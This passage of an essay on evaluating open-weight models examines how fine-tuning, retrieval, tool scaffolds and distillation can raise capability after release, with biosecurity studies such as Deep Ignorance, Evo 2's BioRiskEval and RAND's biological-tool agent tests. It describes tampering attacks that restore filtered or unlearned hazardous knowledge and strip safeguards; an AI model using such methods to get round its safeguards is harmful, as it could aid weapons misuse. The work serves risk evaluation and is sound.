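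This is the best evidence that a developer can build lasting ignorance into an open-weight language model, but the attack was small. It took about 17 hours on two processors, which would cost about $100 at an assumed three dollars per processor-hour. Wallace and colleagues assumed a seven-figure budget for the attacker in the gpt-oss study. If the removed documents were of average length, the strict filter took out roughly 42 billion tokens in the main stage alone, and the attack put back less than 1% of that amount. Most of the removed text was probably harmless, and the attack text was much more concentrated, but a determined attacker could run a larger attack.

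O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone who can run a short attack can probably run a longer one, but they think getting good training data may be the real obstacle. The WMDP datasets and questions cost more than $200,000 to make, and text that would help someone build a weapon should be harder to obtain than these harmless substitutes. That might stop an amateur, but it would be less of an obstacle to someone with a seven-figure budget or to a biotechnology company that already has the data for legitimate reasons.

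The models in this study were also small, and O'Brien and colleagues stopped training them once the unfiltered version passed 50% on the standard WMDP biology test. The researchers attacked their own models, so the result still needs the kind of outside test that has exposed weaknesses in other defences. They acknowledge that their attacks give only a lower bound on the worst case.

Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using text supplied to it. When the researchers gave the filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models used it well, with no change to their weights. Some of the safeguards added after training blocked this, but none of the defences withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied text. O'Brien and colleagues note that a person who can find the right passage could also read it without the model, which limits how much the model adds.

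### Why filtering seemed to do little in gpt-oss

OpenAI's comparison of gpt-oss with o4-mini suggested that filtering had made little difference. OpenAI's study and *Deep Ignorance* filtered differently, made different comparisons and used different tests, so their results don't necessarily conflict.

O'Brien and colleagues chose to remove too much rather than too little. OpenAI reused the filters for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear material that it had built for GPT-4o. But it only halved several other biology datasets, which probably removed few common facts. If a fact appears in ten documents and each has an even chance of removal, the chance that all ten disappear is about one in a thousand. The hazard filters may have removed rarer facts, but Casper and colleagues complain that model cards often don't report how much data the developer filtered, which makes it difficult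 to compare developers' filtering.

The comparison in *Deep Ignorance* is also better controlled, because its models differ in little besides their training data. OpenAI compared two separately developed models, gpt-oss and o4-mini. If gpt-oss was better at biology for reasons unrelated to the filtering, that advantage could have hidden an effect of the filtering.

The choice of test probably also matters. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether models could recall facts. OpenAI's biology tests include finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, which depends more on reasoning and on general laboratory knowledge that a hazard filter would leave in place. A filter could therefore remove much specialised knowledge with little effect on scores in such a test.

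Size is another possibility, since gpt-oss-120b has about 17 times as many parameters as the models in *Deep Ignorance*. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that removing individual tokens, rather than whole documents, works better as models grow, and that the effect is robust to adversarial fine-tuning. But the study tested models only up to about 7 billion parameters, and it warns that the trend could reverse. A sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses.

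I would not expect filtering to work equally well against every kind of harm, either.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering training data can keep a model from learning precise facts that occur in few documents, but does much less to prevent general tendencies such as toxic language or willingness to help with harmful requests. A model doesn't need specialised knowledge to comply with a request, so filtering cannot replace refusals.

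### Filtering in models of DNA

Some open-weight models work with genetic sequences instead of language. The developers of one such model, Evo 2, left viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes animals and plants, out of its training data to keep it from helping anyone design human pathogens. In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) tested whether this protection lasts. They applied their three-part framework, BioRiskEval, to the version of Evo 2 with 7 billion parameters.

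The first part measures how well the model predicts the sequences of human viruses. Fine-tuning on some species improved its predictions for another species of the same genus. Within 50 steps, or less than an hour on one processor, it predicted the unfamiliar species about as well as harmless sequences of a kind in its original training data. The filtering held up better between genera, which are less closely related. In one virus family, 1,000 steps improved the relevant measure by about 20% but didn't bring it to the level of the harmless sequences. In another, 2,000 steps made no significant difference.

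The second part tests how well the model predicts the effects of mutations on a virus by comparing its ranking with laboratory measurements. A correlation of 0 would mean no relationship and 1 a perfect match. Fine-tuning for about 29 processor-hours raised the average correlation from 0.034 to 0.164, close to that of ESM 2, a protein model whose developers had not filtered out these viruses. But Wei and colleagues also got 0.159 without changing the original Evo 2's weights, by fitting a simple statistical model to its internal activity.

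Before fine-tuning, Evo 2 already contained about as much relevant information on mutations in human viruses as the fine-tuned version, but its ordinary output didn't show it. This is a problem for release-time testing, because the model's low initial score had served as evidence that it contained little of this information.

The third part was predicting how deadly influenza strains are in mice. Predictions based on the original model's internal activity had a correlation of 0.46, and fine-tuning improved this by only about 5%. Wei and colleagues ran the same analysis on a Llama language model not trained on genetic sequences. Evo 2's correlation was 77% higher, which implies that Llama's was about 0.26. More than half of the apparent ability may therefore come from simple patterns in the data that have little to do with knowledge of viruses.

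These results don't make Evo 2 a practical weapon. A correlation of 0.164 accounts for less than 3% of the variation in the rankings. In *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Siegel and Henderson put the correlation at around 0.2 and call it far too low for reliable malicious use. In *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* (2026), Righetti, Lukosiute and Black found that a coding agent could help someone without a background in biology weaken Evo 2's protection. However, they judged the risk of misuse to be most likely low because better models were already public.

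Filtering may work less well here because related viruses have similar sequences, so a model can infer much of what the developers left out. Casper and colleagues similarly think that filtering out a whole scientific or technical field can produce a lasting safeguard, but that the evidence for filtering narrower subjects is less encouraging. They also consider it an open question whether dangerous abilities can emerge from data that passed the filter as harmless.

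### Skill the model never had

There is much less evidence on whether fine-tuning can teach a model new skills. OpenAI's protocol training achieved little with gpt-oss, but that was only one model, and it was already heavily trained. Casper and colleagues cite other work in which a small amount of fine-tuning, combined with longer reasoning, raised a model's performance well above what was advertised. This too may have mostly drawn out ability the model already had.

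Hidden ability is already in the published weights, so better elicitation could in principle reveal it before release. New skill depends both on the weights and on what someone adds to them. If a laboratory publishes a valuable dataset two years after a model's release, no earlier test of the model could have included it.

The filtering studies suggest that teaching a model something new is much harder than restoring something it had already learned. Unlearned knowledge returned within 16 steps of fine-tuning, while the filtered language models withstood thousands, and Evo 2 generalised poorly to less closely related viruses. The difficulty should discourage people with little data or patience, but probably not a firm like the biology start-up in METR's example.

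### Can a harsher test give an upper estimate?

Che and colleagues propose testing AI models after modifying them. If modifying a model reveals more ability than any prompt does, the modified model's score could serve as a cautious estimate of what users could get from the original by prompting.

They compared fine-tuning with prompt attacks on 65 models that had undergone unlearning. On 64 of them, the better of two kinds of fine-tuning recovered at least as much biology knowledge as the best of five prompt attacks. The UK AI Security Institute also supplied its own attack, which most of the team had not seen, and fine-tuning did at least as well as that attack on 60 of the 65 models. Three underlying patterns explained 89% of the variation in how well the attacks worked, which gives some reason to hope that new attacks will resemble known ones.

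This is the closest the field has to an empirical upper bound, but the evidence is narrow. All 65 models came from the same Llama model, and most were snapshots from different stages of the same eight training runs, so they are far from 65 independent cases. There were also exceptions. On the original Llama model, which had no knowledge removed, the best prompt attack scored 75% and the best modification 71%. Fine-tuning seems to give a cautious estimate mainly when a model has suppressed knowledge to recover.

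The larger problem is that the comparison with engineering works much better for closed models. Someone who can only prompt a closed model usually can't retrain it as they like, so a fine-tuning test puts more strain on the model than they can. But users commonly fine-tune open-weight models. A test with 128 examples may well cover what they could achieve through prompting, but it doesn't cover what they could achieve by fine-tuning on a million examples. To be cautious about further training, testers would have to train the model harder than anyone else ever will.

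Better standards would at least make the results comparable. Casper and colleagues report that small changes in training settings can determine whether a safeguard survives, and that researchers measure an attacker's effort in different units, such as steps, tokens or computing power. They also note that most research on tamper resistance has focused on fine-tuning, although merging or compressing models can also weaken safeguards. *TamperBench* (2026) combines many attacks and defences in one framework and measures both refusals and general ability after each attack. These measures are suited to testing whether safeguards survive, but a general knowledge test could easily miss a gain in a narrow area of biology.

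Developers could also report how much further training they tested. Others could then check a result such as "the model remained below the threshold after 10,000 steps of training on 300 million tokens of relevant text" and try to beat it. They can't tell how much training was tested if the developer reports only that "the model is below the threshold."

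## Retrieval, tools and agent scaffolds added to unchanged weights

Fine-tuning produces new weights, which others can test if they obtain them. Connecting a model to a search engine or a protein-design program changes only the software around the published weights. This often takes less skill than fine-tuning, because much of the software is available ready-made. In the score *S*(*m*, *c*), it changes the conditions *c* but not the model *m*.

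### What each addition contributes

Retrieval supplies missing facts. The model writes a search query, software fetches matching documents and adds their text to the prompt, and the model answers with that text in view. Suppose the model can answer a share *k* of questions from memory. For the others, the search finds a suitable passage with probability *r*, and the model uses the passage correctly with probability *u*. If the retrieved text never misleads the model, its score is

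*k* + (1 − *k*) × *r* × *u*.

With invented values of 0.5 for *k*, 0.6 for *r* and 0.8 for *u*, retrieval raises the score from 50% to 74%. A developer that filters its training data lowers *k*, so retrieval can add more to the score.

In biology, retrieval should help most with questions that have a written answer, such as what conditions a cell line needs or what a recent paper reported. It helps less when nobody has published the answer. On TroubleshootingBench, for example, a search may find general advice but not the solution. The benefit also varies by field. Browsing accounted for much of gpt-oss's improvement in biology but helped it little in hacking.

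Tools do work that a language model does badly or can't do at all. The model writes a command or a short program, a computer runs it, and the model reads the result. This helps with statistics, dilution arithmetic and comparing two long DNA sequences, where one mistake spoils the answer. A specialised program can add much more. A language model connected to protein-design software needs to choose a suitable program, give it valid input and recognise output that makes no sense, but it doesn't need to be able to design proteins itself. Testing the language model alone on biology questions doesn't measure what this combination can do. However, no program can detect that the cells in a dish look unhealthy unless someone supplies a picture or a measurement.

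A scaffold helps with long work by splitting it into steps, checking each one, and having the model try again when a check fails. If a model gets each of *n* steps right with probability *p*, independently, it completes the whole job with probability *p*ⁿ. A model that is right 95% of the time therefore completes 20 steps only 36% of the time. If a check catches a share *d* of the errors and never rejects correct work, and the model gets one retry, each step succeeds with probability *p* + (1 − *p*) × *d* × *p*. When *d* is 80%, this comes to 98.8%, and the chance of completing all 20 steps rises to about 79%.

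This gain depends on *d*, the share of errors that the check catches. Many software errors show up within seconds, because the program crashes or gives an impossible result. A scaffold should therefore help most with biology done on a computer, such as analysing sequences or running several design programs one after another. It could track a long laboratory project, but it can't check a step until someone reports the outcome.

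Theory also suggests that a scaffold can do more than the bare model. A model that answers after a short stretch of reasoning performs only a limited amount of step-by-step computation, whereas a scaffold can call the model repeatedly as part of a search. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) shows that, if NL ⊄ TC⁰, some scaffolds can solve problems that no model restricted to short reasoning can solve. This assumption, which most theorists believe but nobody has proved, means roughly that circuits of fixed depth can't solve every problem that a search with very little memory can. In the accompanying experiments, models trained to reproduce the results of a scaffolded model of the same size still performed worse than it did. Larger models and longer reasoning narrowed the gap and sometimes closed it.

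### Compute-equivalent gain

It is hard to compare ten extra points on a mathematics test with ten extra points on a test of general knowledge. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit for post-training enhancements, a term that covers anything that improves a finished model without training a new one from scratch. Suppose a model trained with an amount of computing *C* scores *p*, and an enhancement raises its score to *p*\*. Let *C*′ be the amount of training compute that a model without the enhancement would need to score *p*\*. Then

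compute-equivalent gain = *C*′ / *C*.

A gain of 5 means that the enhancement improves the score as much as five times the training compute would. Davidson and colleagues mostly searched published results for cases where a small model with an enhancement did better than a larger model without it, and ran no experiments of their own. For example, GPT-3.5 in an agent scaffold called LATS did better on a programming test than GPT-4 with a simple prompt. They estimated that GPT-4 had taken ten times as much compute to train, so the gain from the scaffold was more than 10.

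| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | One-off cost, as a share of original training compute | Cost of each answer, compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web browser (WebGPT) | About 13 on long-form questions | About 0.01% | Same |
| Calculator, search engine and other tools (Toolformer) | Over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates; none on translation | About 0.1% | Same |
| Retrieval from a text database (RETRO) | 43 on one text-prediction test; almost none on two others | Under 3.3% | Up to 1.1 times |
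| Prompting the model to reason step by step | About 9 on some tests, less on others | None | Up to 10 times |
| Agent scaffold (LATS) | Over 10 on programming | None | About 80 times |
| Rating 100 candidate answers and submitting the best | Over 26 on mathematics | About 0.05% | 200 times |

Most of the enhancements that Davidson and colleagues examined had gains above 5, and some had gains above 20. Fine-tuning a model to use an enhancement typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training, so many more organisations could afford to improve a frontier model than the few that could afford to train one. Running costs varied much more, but someone who needs only a few answers can afford even 200 times the usual cost per answer.

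These figures are mainly of historical interest because they come from models such as GPT-3 and PaLM, and developers have since built several of the enhancements into their models. A current model usually reasons step by step without a special prompt, and its developer has often trained it to browse and run code. Its release-time score may therefore already include these gains, so multiplying that score's equivalent in compute by 5 or 20 again would be wrong. Davidson and colleagues also found smaller gains from step-by-step reasoning in data from newer models, and they suspected that combining enhancements gives less than the product of their separate gains.

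More basically, the measure can be misleading or undefined for agents. If extra training hardly improves a model's score on a test, *C*′ becomes enormous, and a modest improvement looks like a huge gain. If no amount of training would let a bare model do the task, *C*′ doesn't exist. For example, a language model can't run a protein-design program without tools. Davidson and colleagues therefore gave no estimate for several scaffolds, and suggested comparing one agent scaffold with another. OpenAI and ARC Prize, a foundation that publishes AI benchmarks, have since made such comparisons, but they report scores rather than amounts of training compute, so their results can't be used to update the table.

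### An early test with tools

Some developers have given models tools in tests before release. Before releasing Llama 3.1 in July 2024, Meta tested whether it would help people plan a biological or chemical attack, and reported the study in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Pairs of participants had six hours to write a fictional plan. Some pairs had only the internet, while others also had a Llama 3 model that could search the web, retrieve passages from a collection of scientific papers, and run code. Experts scored the plans, and Meta found no significant uplift from the model.

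This was more realistic than questioning the bare model, and the result was typical of its time. The two largest earlier studies in the 2024 review *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* also found no significant uplift, but with 45 and 100 participants, they could have missed a moderate effect.

Meta's result covers only the tools it provided, and it listed no biological design programs among them. Participants in a comparison group with internet access can look up papers without the model, so a model that searches for them saves time but may not find much that they couldn't have found themselves. Operating unfamiliar scientific software is harder for them. A study in which search added little is therefore weak evidence about an agent that runs such software for a novice.

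Someone could put the same Llama 3.1 weights into a scaffold written in 2026. The scaffold might not help much, because Davidson and colleagues found that many enhancements only work well with sufficiently capable models, and Llama 3.1 may be too weak to use newer software reliably. But Meta could not have found out how much it would help by testing the model with the software available in 2024.

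### Agents that operate biological software

Researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, have since tested such agents directly. In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) gave seven models tasks in choosing and running biological software. Four models were closed (Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3) and three were open-weight (DeepSeek v4 Pro, GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2.6).

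The first part of the study tested whether the models could choose a suitable program. It had 61 questions, each asked once with a list of 53 programs and once without. The models could search the web. In 32 of the questions, Lee and colleagues described only what the program should do, such as generate a protein structure. Six of the seven models scored above 80% on these questions when given the list, and open-weight models did about as well as closed ones.

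The other 29 questions described a biological project with some potential for harm, and the model had to work out what kind of program the project needed. Scores were lower here, many between about 30% and 70%, partly because closed models often refused or ran into content filters. But models that answered nearly everything also did worse. The two sets covered different projects and programs, so the drop doesn't prove that context itself confused the models.

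In the second part, the models had to run two programs. EVEscape predicts which mutations help a virus escape antibodies, and the models had to reproduce results from its developers' paper after Lee and colleagues had removed the relevant tables. ESM3 designs proteins, and the models had to use it to produce a new version of an existing one. The EVEscape task used proteins from the Lassa and influenza viruses, and the ESM3 task used the same influenza protein and a harmless fluorescent protein. Each model had up to four hours in a simple scaffold, where it alternated between reasoning and actions and could run code, edit files and search the web. Some models also tried the ESM3 task in the scaffold of Cursor, a commercial programming assistant. Lee and colleagues repeated every combination of model, protein and prompt ten times.

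Most models that attempted the EVEscape task could do it, though not every time. They usually navigated the program's files and described correctly how it worked, and many attempts failed because of the same mistake in handling the data. On the fluorescent protein task, the best open-weight models were about as reliable as the closed ones, but the task was too easy to show which models are better at biological design. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 refused most of the tasks involving viruses, or filters stopped them, so there is little evidence on how well they would have done.

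Some failures looked easy to fix. GPT-5.5 submitted several proteins that lacked the required first amino acid, although the program's output showed this. Grok often stopped trying to run ESM3 because the computer had no graphics processor, although its instructions stated that none was needed. An automatic check would catch the first mistake, and one remark from a user would probably correct the second. Lee and colleagues think their fully automatic, single-prompt test probably underestimates what a person working with the agent could do. Adding biological detail to the prompt helped with the fluorescent protein, but with the influenza protein the models did worse as the prompts became more detailed.

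The study shows what models can do with these tools, but it doesn't measure uplift because it had no human comparison group. Lee and colleagues had already downloaded the programs and installed the software those programs depend on, which might otherwise have been a serious obstacle. They did not make any of the designed proteins in a laboratory or check whether they would work. In practice, a designer would generate many candidates, filter them, and test the best ones in a laboratory.

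Even so, models seem to have become much better at this kind of work. Lee and colleagues mention an earlier OpenAI test with AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures. A fine-tuned version of GPT-4o succeeded in 10% of attempts, and o1 succeeded in none. The tasks differ, so one can't calculate a rate of improvement, but a developer that saw 0% in 2024 could reasonably have concluded that biological software added little to the risk from its model.

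New programs also keep appearing. An earlier RAND index counted more than 1,100 biological tools released since 2019. In *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, expects agents to coordinate several such tools across a whole project, from planning to laboratory automation. It also points out that AI can lower the barriers to misuse without advancing biology, by reducing the expertise people need to use what already exists. An open-weight model that can read documentation and run code may be able to use programs published long after its release, which no release-time test could have included.

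### One model, two scores

The clearest recent demonstration of how much a scaffold can matter comes from outside biology. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026 on the day OpenAI launched the model, reports scores of 62.7% with one scaffold (ARC Prize calls it a "harness") and 99.9% with another.

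With the Standard harness, the model could carry forward only the notes it wrote. The Provider Adapter harness also preserved the model's private reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations so that earlier work stayed available. The two headline scores come from different levels of reasoning effort, but the gap between the harnesses is large at every level.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
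|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

OpenAI had described the likely cause two months earlier in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). It reported that ARC Prize's usual scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest part of the record once it grew too long, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed old material instead of deleting it, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI had an interest in showing that its model was better than its score suggested, but ARC Prize's own results with GPT-6 Astra support the explanation.

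More computing doesn't explain the gap, because the better scaffold for GPT-6 Astra was also cheaper. The run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817, and the one that scored 62.7% cost $26,098. ARC Prize found that the Provider Adapter used 49% fewer tokens across the games that the model solved with both scaffolds. In some other experiments, extra reasoning may have caused part of the improvement. For example, in *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026), the scaffolds with higher average scores on ARC-AGI-3 also had higher average costs.

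Comparisons between models can also mislead when the models use different scaffolds. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that many outlets, including TNW, compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, so the fair comparison was with Astra's 62.7% on that harness. OpenAI's own biology tests had a similar mismatch, because gpt-oss could browse and the rival open models could not.

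### Would biology scores rise as much?

The ARC result shows that a test can miss most of what a model can do if the scaffold leaves out something the model learned to rely on. The same could happen in a biology test, most likely in a long agent task where the model must remember earlier results. Users of an open-weight model can store its reasoning and choose what to feed back to it, even if the test's scaffold discarded that reasoning. A developer that reports a low score on a long biology task should therefore describe the scaffold and show that it suits the model.

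The 37-point gap doesn't carry over to biology. A single virology question has no sequence of moves, so better memory between moves can't add 37 points. The Provider Adapter also supplied no new facts, and some biology questions depend on facts the model doesn't have. ARC Prize notes that its games have fixed rules and clear goals and don't represent the complexity of the real world. The games also respond to each move immediately, unlike a cell culture.

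Scaffolds may also matter less as models improve. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026), a study of agents that do machine-learning engineering, suggests that developers now train models to do much of what scaffolds used to do, such as recovering from a failed step. A strong model in a basic scaffold then tends to catch up with a weaker model in a specialised one. This is only a hypothesis, but it fits the ARC result, because the better scaffold there mostly restored the conditions that OpenAI had trained its model for. If it is right, testing a model in a well-matched ordinary scaffold may show most of what better scaffolding could add, though not what a new biological program could add.

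Testers could measure these effects separately. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) proposes an experiment for programming agents in which the model stays fixed and the scaffold becomes more powerful in stages. The model starts with no tools, then can run tests, then can search for code, and finally can write its own tools and keep them for later rounds. A biology version could show how much of a score comes from retrieval, how much comes from software, and whether the score is still rising at the last stage. That stage deserves particular attention because the model can extend its own tools. When ARC Prize let GPT-6 Astra run code, the model built a small set of programs for each game, including one that compared its predictions with what happened.

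It is less clear how much these additions help people in a laboratory. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with language models did better than novices without them on seven of eight sets of computer-based tasks. But, as on the Virology Capabilities Test, the models alone often did better than the people using them. Lee and colleagues expect a careful person to correct an agent's mistakes, but many novices may make the results worse. An agent that works unattended avoids this problem when the work is done entirely on a computer.

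People still have to do laboratory work by hand. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports in full the trial of 153 near-beginners, which found no significant uplift overall. People with access to the models needed less time and fewer attempts to grow cells successfully, but those who used the models more, or uploaded more pictures, were no more likely to succeed at this. Many experts had predicted a larger effect, according to the research team's own summary, Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* The trial used models from mid-2025, so it can't show how much an agent with newer biological software would help, especially if the agent could also control laboratory equipment.

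## Distillation and successor models

A scaffold written in 2026 can make a 2025 model more useful, and so can training it on the answers of a stronger model released in 2026. In this process, called distillation, the stronger model is the teacher and the weaker one is the student. A developer collects a large number of questions, has the teacher answer them, usually with its reasoning written out, and fine-tunes the student to produce similar text. The developer can then publish the new weights under a new name. Since the developer needs only the teacher's answers, the teacher can be a closed model even when the student is open.

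### DeepSeek's distilled models

The best-documented example is from January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1, an open-weight model that reasons at length before it answers, along with six smaller models distilled from it. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company made the smaller models by fine-tuning existing Qwen and Llama models on 800,000 examples generated with R1, without any reinforcement learning. It tested them on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong secondary-school students, and on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level biology, physics and chemistry. R1's GPQA score in the table comes from *DeepSeek in Healthcare* (2025), a survey of the model's medical uses.

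| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Llama, 70 billion parameters | 70.0% | 65.2% |
| Distilled Qwen, 32 billion | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, 14 billion | 69.7% | 59.1% |
| Distilled Llama, 8 billion | 50.4% | 49.0% |
| Distilled Qwen, 7 billion | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 33.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (for comparison) | 16.0% | 65.0% |
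| GPT-4o (for comparison) | 9.3% | 49.9% |

In mathematics, even the smallest student beat two leading closed models of 2024. An older Qwen mathematics model with 7 billion parameters had scored 7.9% on the same contest, which gives a rough idea of where the students started. The gains from distillation also add to those from other enhancements. When the 7-billion-parameter student answered each question 64 times and DeepSeek took the most common answer, its score rose from 55.5% to 83.3%, slightly above R1's score with single attempts.

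DeepSeek also tested whether a model could perform as well without distillation. It trained a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters by reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps on mathematics, programming and science. That model scored 47.0% on AIME, compared with 72.6% for the distilled model of the same size. The difference on GPQA was smaller, 55.0% against 62.1%.

Extensive reinforcement learning is about the most demanding method a tester might try at release, and OpenAI used it on gpt-oss. Someone who had tested the Qwen model that way would have estimated that it could reach about 47% on AIME. A better training recipe might have raised that estimate, but simple fine-tuning on the teacher's examples produced a much higher score.

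### A teacher that doesn't exist yet

Suppose a student scores *s* on some test, its teacher scores *t*, and distillation closes a share *g* of the gap. The new model then scores

*s* + *g* × (*t* − *s*).

In an invented example, the threshold is 50%, the open model scores 40%, and *g* is 0.5. If the best teacher at release scores 55%, distillation produces a model that scores 47.5%, so a careful tester who tries this will find that it stays below the threshold. A year later, a new teacher scores 75%, and distilling it into the same weights with the same method produces a model that scores 57.5%.

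The tester in this example made no mistake, because the later value of *t* is a property of a different model that nobody had built at release. Prompting or fine-tuning the released model could not have revealed it. Any future value of *t* that testers assumed would be a forecast.

Meta carried out its biological uplift study of Llama 3.1 before releasing the model in July 2024. Six months later, DeepSeek trained the 8-billion-parameter version, among other models, on answers from R1. Meta could not have tested the effect of that training. GPQA is the closest thing to a biology test among the distilled models' published scores, so it's unclear whether the distilled version would have helped participants more than the original in a study like Meta's.

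Distillation doesn't necessarily make an old release dangerous. Someone with access to a new teacher can probably also download a newer open model, which would make a better student. If the teacher is open-weight and runs on hardware they can afford, they may not need a student. Distillation seems most important when the best teacher is a closed model with filters and monitoring, because the student has neither. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues, 2026) found in chemistry that open models can gain some hazardous skill from the outputs of safeguarded ones.

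### The dispute over Kimi K3

The most prominent case of 2026 is disputed. In July, the Chinese developer Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3, which came close to the best American models on popular benchmarks. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, claimed that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable to develop K3. According to NDTV's *US Alleges China's Moonshot Used Anthropic To Build Powerful AI*, he said the company had built a platform for large-scale distillation that switched between methods of access to avoid detection. Moonshot denied the accusations, according to *CNN*, Antena 3's Romanian summary of the American broadcaster's reporting.

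*AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that outside researchers complained that nobody had shown any evidence. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, at first thought it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had used OpenAI's models, according to *OpenAI's Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is 'Pretty Good,' Won't Confirm Distillation* (Constantin, 2026). By the end of September, OpenAI was accusing Moonshot of wide-scale distillation, according to *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026).

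The public evidence of distillation is circumstantial. The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*, a Russian news report, mentions Ryan Greenblatt's finding that K3 identified itself as Claude, Anthropic's model, in a significant share of answers. K3 may have learned this through distillation or from the many Claude conversations on the web. The Insider also reports Anthropic's claim, from February 2026, that Moonshot had held more than 3.4 million exchanges with Claude through fake accounts. If the claim is true, Moonshot had plenty of material, over four times the number of examples DeepSeek used for its student models. But those exchanges predate Fable 5's release, and a pseudonymous commentator quoted by NDTV says Moonshot was already evaluating K3 internally in April or May, too early for much distillation from Fable.

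There is a similar suspicion about GLM-5.2, which Z.AI released in June 2026. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested, without proving it, that the model might be a distillation of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Z.AI did not respond to Axios. Outsiders can test either model, but they can't tell from the scores which teacher models, if any, contributed to them.

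### How far size and base training limit a student

A common reply is that a small model can learn only a limited amount. DeepSeek's scores partly support this. Among its Qwen students, larger models scored higher on both GPQA (science) and AIME (mathematics), and the limit was more severe in science. After subtracting the roughly 25% expected from guessing on GPQA from both models' scores, the smallest student reached only 19% of R1's score. On AIME, where guessing is useless, it reached 36%. The 32-billion-parameter student reached 80% on GPQA, with the same adjustment, and 91% on AIME.

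This pattern makes sense if distillation mainly passes on a way of reasoning, and most of the facts must come from the student model. A small model has less room for facts, and a model trained on filtered data lacks some of them whatever its size. The base model's training matters too. The Llama student, with 70 billion parameters, scored higher on GPQA than a Qwen student less than half its size, but slightly lower on AIME. This is mildly reassuring for biology, because a student that has learned to reason better about mathematics may still have little knowledge of virology. It could look some of it up, though, if someone connects it to a search engine.

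Evidence from the disputed models is harder to use. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), put the model's overall capabilities at about the level of GPT-5.2, which is older than either of its alleged teachers. In a joint British and American test, K3 completed an average of 17 steps of a 32-step cyberattack, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American systems, according to CTC Sentinel (2026), a counterterrorism journal. If Moonshot and Z.AI did use distillation to train these models, the results fell well short of the teachers. However, The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* treats K3's weakness in hacking and mathematics as a possible sign of distillation. If that weakness is used to infer that K3 was distilled, it can't also be used as evidence that distilled models are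 weak.

There is also considerable evidence against a tight limit. DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student came within about seven points of R1 on AIME with roughly a twentieth of the parameters. The company did not use reinforcement learning on its students, but expected that adding it could improve them substantially. Size hardly constrains the largest open models, such as K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters.

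DeepSeek concluded that progress beyond current limits may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning. That seems right for the frontier as a whole, but a tester wants to know whether one particular model could cross a threshold, which may be well below the frontier by the time someone trains that model by distillation. A model's size does set some maximum on its capability, but nobody has a method for calculating that maximum from the weights. For the Qwen model, an estimate based on the results of extensive reinforcement learning would have been far too low.

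### Copies of copies

Distilled models are part of a much larger group of derivative models, which people make from published weights. Most derivatives are simpler than distilled models. Some are ordinary fine-tunes, and others are quantised copies, which store the parameters with less precision to save memory. A merge combines the weights of two or more models, for example by averaging them. Any of these derivatives can become the starting point for another.

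IBM's Granite 3.1, for example, had 146 derivatives on Hugging Face, according to *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025). Together with the original, they spanned five generations. Eighteen descended directly from the original, five as fine-tunes and 13 as quantised copies. Only two of the 18, both fine-tunes, had descendants of their own, but one of them had many. Across the site, Laufer and colleagues found that merges were considerably rarer than other derivatives.

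Hugging Face hosted 631,866 models in April 2024, according to *Adversarial Robustness of Open-source Text Classification Models and Fine-Tuning Chains* (2024). Laufer and colleagues analysed 1.86 million the following year. Many are small or unrelated to biology, and fewer than half have had 200 downloads. But the count excludes all derivatives that people kept private.

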